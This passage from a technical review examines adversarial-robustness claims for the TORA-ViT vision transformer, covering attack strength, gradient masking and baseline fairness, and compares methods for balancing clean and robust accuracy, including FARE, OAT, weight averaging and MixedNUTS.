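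Li and Xu do not explain the jump, but a weighted sum of two losses can easily produce one. Suppose training can reach two good settings of the gates, and the second has a robust loss 0.2 lower and a clean loss 0.3 higher than the first. The second has the lower total loss only if 0.2λ is more than 0.3(1 − λ), which means λ above 0.6. Training would switch abruptly from the first setting to the second at that point. The jump could also be chance, since each row has only one reported result.

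Li and Xu point out that accuracy on the ImageNet variants follows clean accuracy, not robustness to attacks. Between the lowest and highest λ, accuracy falls by more than half on ImageNet-A but by only 4 points on ImageNet-R, where it stays well above the 42.0% of the frozen network with a new head. In the fully trained networks of Rebuffi and colleagues, adversarial training also cut ImageNet-A accuracy by more than half, but it raised ImageNet-R accuracy.

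### Simpler modules, single heads and smaller backbones

The three simpler ways of tuning the same frozen network differ most on the variants when λ is 0.9:

| Method | FGSM | PGD-5 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head only | 42.0% | 16.3% | 12.9% | 40.2% | 62.5% |
| One new adapter per block | 53.1% | 30.1% | 3.1% | 21.4% | 78.7% |
| AdapterFusion | 66.2% | 55.3% | 20.4% | 51.7% | 42.9% |
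| TORA-ViT | 74.2% | 57.5% | 22.2% | 53.7% | 41.6% |

A single adapter per block resists attacks better than a new head does, but it performs far worse on unusual pictures, evidently because it overwrote useful features of the pretrained network. The two designs with a gate avoided this and perform similarly to each other on those pictures.

Li and Xu also tested TORA-ViT's accuracy head and robustness head separately. At λ = 0.5, the accuracy head reached 83.4% on clean images and 36.6% under PGD, while the robustness head reached 83.0% and 39.8%. The accuracy head was better on clean images and the robustness head better under attack at every λ. But the gap was never more than 0.6 points on clean images or 3.2 points under PGD, so the choice of head matters much less than λ. Li and Xu do not say whether they attacked each head separately. If they attacked the joint prediction instead, the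 PGD figures for the single heads are probably too high.

From the same comparison, Li and Xu conclude that adversarial training helps with other kinds of perturbation mainly when clean accuracy is high. Part of their evidence is that the robustness head does better on ImageNet-A at low λ and the accuracy head does better at high λ. But the accuracy head leads by only 0.32 points at λ = 0.9, or 24 of the 7,500 images, and by 6 images at λ = 0.5, and these differences are too small to support the conclusion.

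In their supplement, Li and Xu repeat the experiment with two smaller backbones, ViT-S/16 (about 22 million parameters) and ViT-Ti/16 (about 6 million), and compare both with RVT, a vision transformer with redesigned blocks.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD-5 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-S | 81.9% | 51.8% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| TORA-ViT-S/16, λ = 0.1 | 83.6% | 48.1% | 22.5% | 45.1% |
| TORA-ViT-S/16, λ = 0.5 | 82.1% | 54.2% | 37.8% | 37.4% |
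| TORA-ViT-S/16, λ = 0.9 | 78.6% | 73.3% | 56.6% | 20.5% |
| RVT-Ti | 79.2% | 42.7% | 18.9% | 14.4% |
| TORA-ViT-Ti/16, λ = 0.1 | 82.1% | 38.5% | 13.8% | 33.2% |
| TORA-ViT-Ti/16, λ = 0.5 | 80.9% | 44.4% | 29.5% | 26.8% |
| TORA-ViT-Ti/16, λ = 0.9 | 77.5% | 63.3% | 47.9% | 10.2% |

The small model scores 56.6% under PGD at λ = 0.9, almost as good as the base model's 57.5%. The results for the tiny model are harder to believe. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, measured 73.5% clean accuracy for an ordinary ViT-Ti/16 from a public model library. They used only 1,000 pictures, so the figure has a sampling error of almost three points either way, but TORA-ViT is 8.6 points more accurate at λ = 0.1 and still 4 points more accurate at λ = 0.9. That would mean that training small modules for nine epochs, many of them on attacked pictures, raised a finished network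 far above its normal accuracy. A better starting checkpoint might explain some of the gap, but the result needs an independent check.

### Is the comparison with other models fair?

The starting checkpoint matters for the base model too. Li and Xu used weights from Andreas Steiner and colleagues but do not state which images those weights were pretrained on. Their comparison lists a ViT-B/16 by Steiner's group with 79.9% clean accuracy, close to the 80.2% of the frozen backbone with a new head. If TORA-ViT started from that model, its modules improved robustness and also raised clean accuracy by about four points.

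The backbone may instead have been pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection of 14 million pictures. Paul and Chen list 83.97% for a ViT-B/16 pretrained this way, and Lovisotto and colleagues measured 85.0% for an ordinary ViT-B on their 1,000 pictures. TORA-ViT's 84.1% would then be unremarkable. The 80.2% would also make sense if the backbone had not yet been fine-tuned on the 1,000 standard classes, because a new head can only use the features the backbone already has. This explanation seems more likely, but the paper does not confirm it.

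The difference affects the claim that TORA-ViT outperforms all earlier models on clean images. DeiT and T2T-ViT, two of the transformers in the comparison, were trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. If TORA-ViT's backbone was trained on ten times as many, part of its advantage comes from the extra data. The ImageNet-C figures may not be comparable either, because Li and Xu describe 19 kinds of corruption, while the standard score averages over 15.

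The comparison of robustness is even less equal. The strongest competitor under attack is a version of RVT-B, with 53.0% accuracy under FGSM and 29.9% under PGD. Like the other models for which Li and Xu list attack results, RVT relies on its architecture and data augmentation, not on training with FGSM or PGD. PyramidAT, which was trained on attacked images, has no attack results in the comparison. TORA-ViT's lead of 27.6 points at λ = 0.9 is therefore mostly due to training against attacks, which these competitors did not do. With λ = 0.1, TORA-ViT has 23.3% accuracy under PGD and is no more robust than PiT-B, an ordinary transformer with 23.7%.

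Li and Xu took their attack settings from the paper that introduced RVT. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) notes that RVT's developers had not tested it against stronger attacks such as AutoAttack. Li and Xu did not test TORA-ViT against such attacks either.

### Why results at 1/255 and 4/255 are not comparable

TORA-ViT's 57.5% is not directly comparable with the 56.2% of the adversarially trained ViT-B/16 from Rebuffi and colleagues, which was measured under 40 steps of PGD at 4/255. That attack can change each pixel value four times as much as the one used on TORA-ViT.

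A network is at least as robust at 1/255 as at 4/255, because every perturbation allowed at the smaller radius is also allowed at the larger one. If accuracy falls linearly as the radius grows, the adversarially trained network, with 76.9% clean accuracy and 56.2% at 4/255, would have about 72% at 1/255. The token blend with β = 0.4 has 80.5% clean accuracy and 44.9% at 4/255, so it would also have about 72% at 1/255. On this estimate, the blend would be about 14 points more robust than TORA-ViT with λ = 0.9, which has almost the same clean accuracy. The linear fall is an assumption, and testing the token blend at 1/255 would give better evidence.

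The published results don't show TORA-ViT's accuracy at a radius of 4/255, which could be anywhere from 0% to 57.5%. An ordinary ViT-B/16 has no robust accuracy at that radius, whereas TORA-ViT's frozen backbone with a new head still has 15.5% under PGD-5 at 1/255. A few points of robustness at 1/255 may therefore mean very little at 4/255.

PGD-5 is also a weak attack. With steps of half the radius, a pixel value needs four of the five steps to cross the allowed range, which leaves only one for correction. Results from Shao and colleagues on ordinary networks show how much a better attack can matter, even compared with 40 steps of PGD. The radius is 0.26/255.

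| Network | PGD-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16 with convolutional front end | 45.5% | 27.7% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The difference ranges from zero to 24 points, so nobody can correct a PGD result by subtracting a standard amount.

### What can go wrong when training uses one step

TORA-ViT trained only on FGSM pictures. A single step works well if the loss rises steadily along its path, but training can bend the loss so that it doesn't. Let $t$ be the fraction of the radius that an attack has covered, and suppose that the loss rises by

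$$4t(1-t).$$

FGSM steps straight to $t=1$, where the increase in loss is zero, so the network looks perfectly robust. A step half as long stops at $t=0.5$, where the loss is 1 higher. Further training on FGSM pictures doesn't remove this bump, because FGSM always steps over it. In catastrophic overfitting, such bumps appear for most pictures within a short period of training. Accuracy under FGSM then stays high while accuracy under PGD collapses. Lovisotto and colleagues mention that earlier work had observed catastrophic overfitting in vision transformers. It also ruined some of the one-step runs of Rebuffi and colleagues at 4/255.

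TORA-ViT did not collapse in this way, since it still has 57.5% accuracy under PGD-5. Its small training radius probably helped. Over a short distance, the change in loss due to the slope grows in proportion to the radius, and the change due to curvature grows with its square. Relative to the slope, curvature therefore matters only a quarter as much at 1/255 as at 4/255. Failures should therefore be less likely at the smaller radius, but training could still increase the curvature, and this expectation needs to be checked by measurements on vision transformers. The short training may also have helped, since one-step training in Croce and Hein's experiments caused catastrophic overfitting in the longer runs of 100 passes through the data.

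The network may still have a milder problem, which is that it learned to resist FGSM better than it resists attacks in general. The results at λ = 0.9 suggest this, where FGSM makes TORA-ViT misclassify 7.7% of the pictures it otherwise classifies correctly, and PGD-5 makes it misclassify 28.4%. For AdapterFusion, which was trained with the same attack, the figures are 16.7% and 30.4%. TORA-ViT's lead over AdapterFusion shrinks from 8 points under FGSM to 2.2 under PGD-5, and a stronger attack might eliminate it.

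### When gradients mislead the attack

Gradient masking can inflate robust accuracy even under attacks with many steps. Eskandar and colleagues saw this when they combined prompt tuning with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their prompted network had 94.8% clean accuracy and 90.3% under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 82.5% under FGSM. This was a warning sign, because FGSM takes only one step and should not do more damage than PGD. The PGD attack had computed its gradients on the frozen network without the prompts. When they included the prompts, PGD reduced accuracy to 3.0%. RayS, an attack that uses the network's predictions instead of gradients, reduced it to 5.1%.

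This mistake is unlikely with TORA-ViT, because in Li and Xu's equations the attack acts on the complete network, including its adapters and gates. But another kind of masking can occur even when the attack uses the correct gradients.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of a frozen, ordinary classifier. They trained only this front end, on attacked pictures, for at most one epoch with a very low learning rate. The front end barely changed the image, contained no random parts and let gradients pass through a direct connection. Its developers had every reason to expect an ordinary attack to work. They tested a vision transformer with this front end on 200 ImageNet pictures at 4/255:

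| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 79% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from the network's outputs | 62% |
| The gradient attacks in AutoAttack | 48% |
| Square Attack | 21% |
| PGD with gradients that bypass the front end | 0% |

The sampling error is up to nine points, which does not matter for differences of this size. The last attack worked because the front end barely changes its input. Boytsov and colleagues could therefore compute the gradients on the frozen classifier alone and apply the result to the whole network.

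They describe three signs of masking:

- Accuracy falls too slowly as the radius grows. Their networks still classified some pictures correctly at a radius of 255/255, where an attacker can replace the picture completely.
- An attack without gradients does more damage than one with gradients. In normal adversarially trained networks the opposite is true. A robust ResNet-50 had 53% accuracy under PGD and 62% under PGD with estimated gradients.
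- An attack that bypasses the suspicious component succeeds where the direct attack fails.

The experiment is relevant because TORA-ViT also combines a frozen, ordinary network with new modules that learn from attacked pictures in a few epochs. The designs differ in that TORA-ViT's modules change the features in every block and its learning rate of 0.0001 is about a hundred times higher. The similarity makes the defect a real risk for TORA-ViT but doesn't show that TORA-ViT has it.

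### Weak gradients through attention

Self-attention is a further source of misleading gradients in transformers. A change to the input can affect the output of self-attention by changing the values or the attention weights. For one image, Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values in the first six blocks of several vision transformers. An ordinary attack therefore mainly changes the values and does little to redirect attention.

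One attack targets the attention scores before the softmax. It changes only a 16 by 16 pixel square in the corner of the image, 0.5% of its area. PGD with the usual loss and 250 steps left an ordinary ViT-B with 13.5% accuracy. When the attack also drew the class token's attention to the square, accuracy fell to 2.6%. For DeiT-B, adding the attention target lowered accuracy only from 36.0% to 33.7%. The effect may be smaller for attacks that slightly change the whole image. A gradient-free attack was weaker than either version, leaving ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, so such attacks cannot always expose weaknesses that gradient-based attacks miss.

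TORA-ViT has this weakness in its gates as well as in its frozen attention layers. Each gate weight is a sigmoid of the difference $d$ between two scores, and the sigmoid's slope is

$$\sigma'(d) = \sigma(d)\,(1-\sigma(d)).$$

The gate's slope is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, about 0.0066 when they differ by 5, and about 0.000045 when they differ by 10. If training has pushed the gates towards one adapter or the other, an attack on the final prediction gets almost no information about how to switch them back. Differences this large can easily arise because Li and Xu omit the divisor that normally keeps the scores small. They do not report how large the differences are in the trained network.

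### The evidence in TORA-ViT's favour

Several results are evidence against severe gradient masking. At every λ, accuracy is 15 to 25 points lower under PGD-5 than under FGSM, as expected of a network with useful gradients. At λ = 0.9, PGD lowers accuracy by 23 points from its clean level, whereas it lowered the accuracy of Boytsov and colleagues' masked transformer by only 3. Accuracy under both attacks also rises consistently with λ, which would be unlikely if the robustness were only an artefact.

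Partial masking could still produce all of these results. When AutoAttack replaced PGD, the corrected prompts of Eskandar and colleagues kept only 52% of their measured robustness, while SAFT, which trains 5% of a network's weights, kept 94%. If the same proportions applied to TORA-ViT with λ = 0.9, its accuracy at 1/255 would be between 30% and 54%. This range is only a rough guide, because both examples come from CIFAR-10 and use other kinds of modules. It suggests that the adapters add some real robustness, since even 30% is about twice the 16.3% measured for the version with only a new head, and the 16.3% would also fall under AutoAttack.

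No independent group appears to have retested TORA-ViT. The closest follow-up is *Harnessing Edge Information for Improved Robustness in Vision Transformers*, by Li, Du and Xu (2024), two of whom developed TORA-ViT. They introduce EdgeNet, which feeds the outlines of objects into a frozen transformer, and report 83.7% clean accuracy, 69.8% under FGSM and 48.8% under PGD. They use the same attacks at 1/255 and quote the original figures for TORA-ViT. They also tested perturbations made for other networks, but only on EdgeNet and its plain backbone.

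### What an adequate test would include

A retest should begin with AutoAttack at 1/255, with gradients computed through the complete network. On 5,000 pictures, the sampling error would be about 1.4 points either way. PGD with 50 or more steps and several random starts would show whether five steps were too few. Repeating the attacks at 2/255, 4/255 and larger radii would make the results comparable with other work and show whether accuracy reaches zero once the attacker can change the picture enough.

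AutoAttack includes Square Attack, and the tester should report its result separately. If it breaks many pictures that survive the gradient attacks, the gradients are probably misleading. But the masked transformer still had 21% accuracy under Square Attack, so a complete test also needs attacks designed for TORA-ViT:

- one that treats the gate weights as constants when it computes gradients, so that nearly flat sigmoids cannot distort them;
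- one that adds the differences between the gate scores to its loss, to push the gates towards the accuracy adapter;
- one that makes perturbations on the frozen backbone, or on a TORA-ViT with a different λ, and transfers them to the network under test.

An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of these attacks. The tester should also run the same attacks at the same radii on AdapterFusion and an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 to find out whether TORA-ViT's design itself is good. Retraining TORA-ViT with two-step PGD at 4/255 would show whether its adapters can provide robustness at the usual radius.

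## Other ways to set the balance, and what each costs

Besides using the token blend or TORA-ViT, a developer can set the balance by changing the attack used in training, averaging the weights of trained networks, giving the network an extra input, or mixing the outputs of two networks. The last three methods avoid retraining for every new balance, but some need a second network.

### The radius of the training attack

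Many methods set the balance with a weight on the robust loss, as TRADES does. Another control is the radius of the training attack, which *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses for CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and outputs the class whose phrase has the closest vector. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no further training on the classes.

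Their method, FARE, fine-tunes the image encoder $\phi$ with the loss

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder. The attack pushes the picture's vector away from its original position, and training pulls it back. No labels are necessary. The clean picture is itself one of the allowed $z$, so a small loss also keeps clean vectors close to the originals. Systems built on CLIP can then use the new encoder without retraining.

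The table gives average accuracy on 13 datasets not used in the fine-tuning. TeCoA is an earlier method that fine-tunes CLIP with ImageNet labels. The test used two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, with 100 steps each.

| Encoder | Training radius | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
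| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Doubling FARE's training radius lowers clean accuracy by 5.9 points. It raises accuracy by 11.9 points under the stronger attack but by only 2.8 under the weaker one (2/255). With TeCoA, the larger radius lowers accuracy even under the weaker attack, so training against a stronger attack than the model will actually face can reduce both clean and robust accuracy.

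FARE outperforms TeCoA only on tasks outside the training set. On ImageNet, TeCoA trained at 2/255 has 80.2% clean accuracy and 37.3% robust accuracy at 4/255, while FARE has 74.2% and 16.6%.

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a large encoder, ViT-L/14, for two epochs on ImageNet with ten-step PGD. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP originally. That is little compute for one encoder, but each perturbation radius requires a separate run and copy of the weights.

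### The number of attack steps

*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) varies how long the attack runs between weight updates. Its method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, adds LoRA matrices of rank 2 to both of CLIP's encoders and trains them on a few labelled images per class. The results below are for ImageNet with a ViT-B/16. PGD takes 20 steps at a radius of 2, presumably 2/255.

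| Attack steps per update | Clean, 16 pictures per class | PGD, 16 pictures per class | Clean, 1 picture per class | PGD, 1 picture per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary LoRA) | 73.41% | 5.51% | 70.24% | 4.73% |
| 1 | 72.03% | 30.24% | 56.02% | 17.10% |
| 2 | 71.96% | 48.73% | 54.76% | 19.44% |
| 4 | 71.69% | 50.08% | 53.14% | 21.70% |
| 10 | 67.00% | 57.56% | 42.88% | 22.38% |

With 16 images per class, going from one step to two raises accuracy under PGD by 18 points and barely lowers clean accuracy. Going from two steps to ten raises accuracy under PGD by another 9 points but lowers clean accuracy by 5. With one image per class, ten steps lower clean accuracy by 27 points and raise accuracy under PGD by less than 18. This fits the view that robust training needs more data.

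In the published algorithm, each of these steps averages the gradient over a batch and updates one perturbation for all the pictures in it, whereas PGD computes a separate perturbation for each picture. A shared perturbation is a weaker attack, which may be why extra steps help so much. A training update with ten attack steps takes 11 forward and backward passes, compared with 2 for one step.

Starting with strong attacks can also ruin the training. Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, trained LoRA modules for CLIP against a fixed PGD attack, and clean accuracy fell to 4.80% on Oxford Pets (photographs of cats and dogs) and to 1.14% on UCF101 (frames from videos of human actions). DAC-LoRA instead strengthens the attack gradually. It measures how much an attack could still achieve with

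$$c(x') = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x'-x,\, g\rangle ,$$

where $x'$ is the attacked picture and $g$ the gradient of the loss there. If the loss were linear, $c$ would be the largest increase still available within the radius. It is zero when every pixel with a nonzero gradient has already moved as far as possible in the harmful direction. Training stops each attack once $c$ falls below a threshold, and lowers that threshold to zero over time.

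On UCF101, this gave 71.85% clean and 37.75% robust accuracy. On Oxford Pets, it gave 81.98% and 44.45%. Umrajkar lists ordinary LoRA's clean accuracy on Oxford Pets as 80.99%, but this is probably a typo for 89.99%, the figure Ghiasvand and colleagues give, because the two papers' other baseline figures for the same network agree exactly. If so, DAC-LoRA lost about eight points of clean accuracy. Umrajkar tested only with PGD.

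### Averaging whole networks

A developer can also average all the weights of an ordinary and a robust network, giving the robust one a share of $w$ and the ordinary one $1-w$. This failed completely for the two ViT-B/16 models that Rebuffi and colleagues had trained separately. It worked for Croce and colleagues, who trained a ViT-B/16 adversarially on ImageNet, then fine-tuned a copy on clean pictures for between a third of an epoch and three epochs. The shared starting point keeps the two networks' internal units aligned. Averaging the two networks gave a gradual transition between robust and clean accuracy, with robustness tested by 40 steps of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD at 4/255.

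Croce and colleagues started from the robust network because they had found that brief adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary one does not work well. This is inconvenient for developers, who usually have an ordinary network. TeCoA's results suggest that such fine-tuning can sometimes work. Two epochs at 4/255 gave ordinary CLIP 75.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 44.3% under attack at that radius, though with a larger model and ten-step attacks.

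Averaging can also combine more than two networks. Croce and colleagues mixed an ordinary network with three that resist L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, and tried 460 mixtures on each of the eight image datasets that Rebuffi and colleagues used. The best mixture for each dataset gave an average accuracy of 64.24%, compared with 61.23% for the best token blend, but choosing it required labelled images from every dataset, about 100 for a reliable choice. The best single mixture for all eight datasets averaged 59.46%, less than the token blend. For conflict stimuli, the best mixtures gave the ordinary network a weight of −0.4, which presumably subtracts some of its preference for texture.

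A competing approach keeps the new network close to the original during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, call their version PMG-AFT. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{robust}} + \alpha L_{\text{general}} + \beta L_{\text{clean}} .$$

The first term is the usual loss on attacked pictures. The second compares the new network's outputs on those pictures with the outputs of the frozen original, and the third compares them with the new network's outputs on clean pictures. The original can guide training because the attack targets the new network, which presumably leaves the original's outputs useful on many attacked pictures.

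The results are averages over 16 datasets for a CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, with attacks at 1/255.

| Method | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.98% | 17.38% | 1.74% | – |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | 10.33% | 551 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.71% | 31.95% | 17.91% | 849 |

PMG-AFT has higher clean and robust accuracy than TeCoA, but its measured robustness falls by almost half under AutoAttack. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also affect the balance. Without the third loss term, PMG-AFT reached 58.28% clean accuracy and 28.44% accuracy under PGD.

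Wang and colleagues also report that PMG-AFT beats averaging the original and fine-tuned weights on both natural and robust accuracy. But their plot has only one point per method, so it doesn't compare PMG-AFT with the whole range of averages. The main advantage of averaging is that users can choose any point in that range without retraining.

LoRA could make such averaging much cheaper to store. If the fine-tuned weight matrix is $W_0 + \alpha BA$, then

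$$(1-w)\,W_0 + w\,(W_0+\alpha BA) = W_0 + w\,\alpha BA .$$

Multiplying a LoRA correction by $w$ is the same as taking a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned matrices. A user could therefore adjust the strength of an adversarially trained module without storing a second network. Tests are needed to show whether robustness would fall gradually or, as in the token blend, suddenly.

### A network that takes the balance as an input

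*Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trains a single network for many balances. Its method, OAT, gives the network a weight $\lambda$ with each picture. The same $\lambda$ weights the robust loss against the clean loss, as in TORA-ViT's second training phase.

During training, each picture gets a random $\lambda$ from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. The network learns to work at each setting, so the user can pick $\lambda$ after training.

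A vector represents each value of $\lambda$, and small networks turn this vector into a scale $\gamma_c$ and an offset $\beta_c$ for every channel $c$ of the internal representation:

$$h_c \;\mapsto\; \gamma_c(\lambda)\,h_c + \beta_c(\lambda).$$

For example, if $\gamma_c$ is 1 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.1 at $\lambda = 1$, the network nearly switches that channel off in its most robust setting.

Giving the network $\lambda$ as an input was not enough by itself. With ordinary batch normalization on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the input had almost no effect. Robust accuracy stayed between 61.81% and 62.62% for every $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. As in AdvProp, adding a second set of BatchNorm layers solved the problem, with one set used for $\lambda = 0$ and the other for all other values. A single network then ranged from 94.43% clean and 62.16%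 robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust, with robust accuracy measured under seven-step PGD at 8/255. It also worked at values of $\lambda$ not seen in training, such as 0.15, and roughly matched networks trained separately for each value.

The extra layers add little computation, about 1.7% in a version of OAT built on a ResNet-34. The robustness figures are less certain, because the strongest attack in the main comparisons was PGD with 20 steps. The most accurate setting surprisingly still has 37% robust accuracy, while the token blend has almost none in clean mode. The datasets differ, but the 37% figure should still be checked with AutoAttack. All of OAT's tests used convolutional networks. The same idea could plausibly work in a vision transformer, since Rebuffi and colleagues switched one between modes by changing only its layer-norm scales and offsets.

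### Mixing the outputs of two networks

Yatong Bai and colleagues leave both networks unchanged and mix their predictions. If $g$ gives the class probabilities of an accurate network and $h$ those of a robust one, the mixture is

$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x).$$

The mixture can survive an attack that completely fools the accurate network. Let $m$ be the robust network's confidence margin, its probability for the right class minus its highest probability for any other. In the worst case, the accurate network gives a wrong class a probability of 1. The right class still wins if

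$$\alpha m > 1-\alpha, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

$\alpha$ must be greater than 0.5, because at 0.5 the margin would have to be more than 1, which is impossible. At $\alpha = 0.75$, a margin of more than one third is enough. Suppose that on an attacked picture the robust network gives the right class 70% and a wrong class 20%, while the standard network gives that wrong class 100%. The mixture then gives the right class 52.5% and the wrong one 40%, so it classifies the picture correctly.

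The accurate network can correct the robust one when the robust one is wrong with low confidence. If the robust network gives the right class 35% and a wrong one 45% on a clean picture, and the accurate network gives the right class 100%, the mixture gives them 51% and 34%. Mixing therefore works best when the robust network has large margins on its right answers, even under attack, and small margins on its mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that robust networks tend to have this pattern of margins.

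*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) trains an additional small network to choose $\alpha$ for each picture. *MixedNUTS* (2024) keeps $\alpha$ fixed and transforms the robust network's scores before the softmax to exaggerate the difference in margins. Part of this transformation raises the scores to a power and rescales them. With two classes, scores of 3 and 1 give a margin of 0.76, and scores of 1.2 and 1 give a margin of 0.10. Squaring and halving the scores changes these margins to 0.96 and 0.11. MixedNUTS only needs to search for a few constants and doesn't train either network.

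| Dataset and radius | Model | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Robust network alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Robust Swin-L alone | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. On ImageNet it gains 2.6 and loses 1.1. However, it has to run a second complete network on every picture.

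### The methods compared

MixedNUTS has strong test results and is the easiest choice for a developer who already has an accurate network and a robust one and can accept the extra computation. Averaging related networks avoids that computation. The token blend avoids it too, and doesn't require storing a second network, but it must be trained from scratch. The attacks in the last column show how thoroughly each method was tested, but they differ in radius and dataset, so they can't be used to rank the methods by robustness.

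| Method | Extra training | Extra parameters in use | Passes per image | Balance adjustable after training? | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 2 epochs per radius | None | 1 | No | Two AutoAttack attacks, 4/255 |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA | One short run per setting | None after merging | 1 | No | PGD-20, radius 2 |
| PMG-AFT | 10 epochs per setting | None | 1 | No | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
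| Averaged networks | Up to 3 epochs from a robust network | None, but a second network in storage | 1 | Yes | 40-step self-adjusting PGD, 4/255 |
| OAT | One run from scratch | Small conditioning layers, second BatchNorm set | 1 | Yes | PGD-20, 8/255 |
| Adaptive smoothing | A small mixing network | Second network and mixing network | 2 | Yes, chosen for each picture | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| MixedNUTS | None | Second network | 2 | Yes | AutoAttack, 4/255 on ImageNet |
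| Token blend | 300 epochs from scratch | 768 | 1 | Yes | PGD-40 for blends, AutoAttack and a targeted attack for the robust mode, 4/255 |
| TORA-ViT | 9 epochs, then 3 per new λ | About 23 million | 1, with 48% more computation | No | PGD-5, 1/255 |

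## What attention maps show about the two kinds of features

Li and Xu use maps of the gate's weights to argue that TORA-ViT's accuracy adapter and robustness adapter extract different kinds of features. The accuracy adapter's weights are highest on the context of a photograph, and the robustness adapter's are highest on the main object. At λ = 0.1 the accuracy adapter has the higher weights overall, and the robustness adapter's few bright spots fall mostly on the object. At λ = 0.9 this is reversed. The contrast is clearest at λ = 0.5, where the two adapters have similar total weights but in different regions. Li and Xu conclude that the maps "empirically" prove the theory behind their design, in which robust features add little accuracy and the most predictive features are fragile.

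The maps are much weaker evidence than that, partly because of how Li and Xu made them and partly because a feature's location in the image does not determine whether it is robust.

### From gate weights to a map

In each block, the gate has a table of 197 by 197 weights for each adapter. Li and Xu average each table down to one number per token, then multiply each token's numbers across the 12 blocks. They do not say which tokens they average over. Averaging over the tokens that receive information would show how strongly the network uses an adapter's version of each patch, while averaging over the tokens that supply information would show which adapter each patch draws on.

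The two adapters' weights for any pair of tokens add up to 1, so their averages do too. If the accuracy adapter averages 0.6 on a patch of grass, the robustness adapter must average 0.4 there. Within a block, each map is therefore 1 minus the other, and the second map adds no information. If the accuracy adapter has higher weights on the background than on the object, the reverse must hold for the robustness adapter. Training determines the direction of this contrast, and it could have produced the opposite pattern or one unrelated to the object.

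The fixed sum also means that a bright background in the accuracy adapter's map shows only that the gate uses that adapter's version of those patches, not that the network as a whole relies more on the background.

Multiplying across blocks then exaggerates small differences:

| Weights in every block | Ratio after 12 blocks |
|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.6 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 11 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 130 |

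A single block can also dominate the product. Suppose the accuracy adapter's weight on a patch is 0.99 in one block and 0.45 in the other eleven. Its product is still about 11 times the robustness adapter's, even though the robustness adapter has the larger weight in eleven of the twelve blocks.

Multiplying position by position also assumes that a token represents the same patch throughout the network. But self-attention mixes information between tokens in every block, so a token that started as a patch of grass may later contain much information about the cow standing on it.

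Li and Xu show selected photographs and give no measure of how well the maps overlap with the object. Anyone with outlines of the objects could calculate this overlap for each block across thousands of pictures and compare it with the overlap for untrained gates.

### Location and robustness are separate questions

A feature is robust if it survives an attack, wherever in the picture it lies. All four combinations are possible, as in these invented examples for a photograph of a fish:

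| | On the object | In the background |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The outline of the body | A large area of blue water |
| Fragile | A faint pattern in the scales | A faint pattern of ripples |

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4/255 cannot turn blue water into green grass, so the colour of the water may survive an attack better than the scales do. The high-frequency experiments of Shao and colleagues suggest that fine texture is often vulnerable to attack, and objects have a lot of it.

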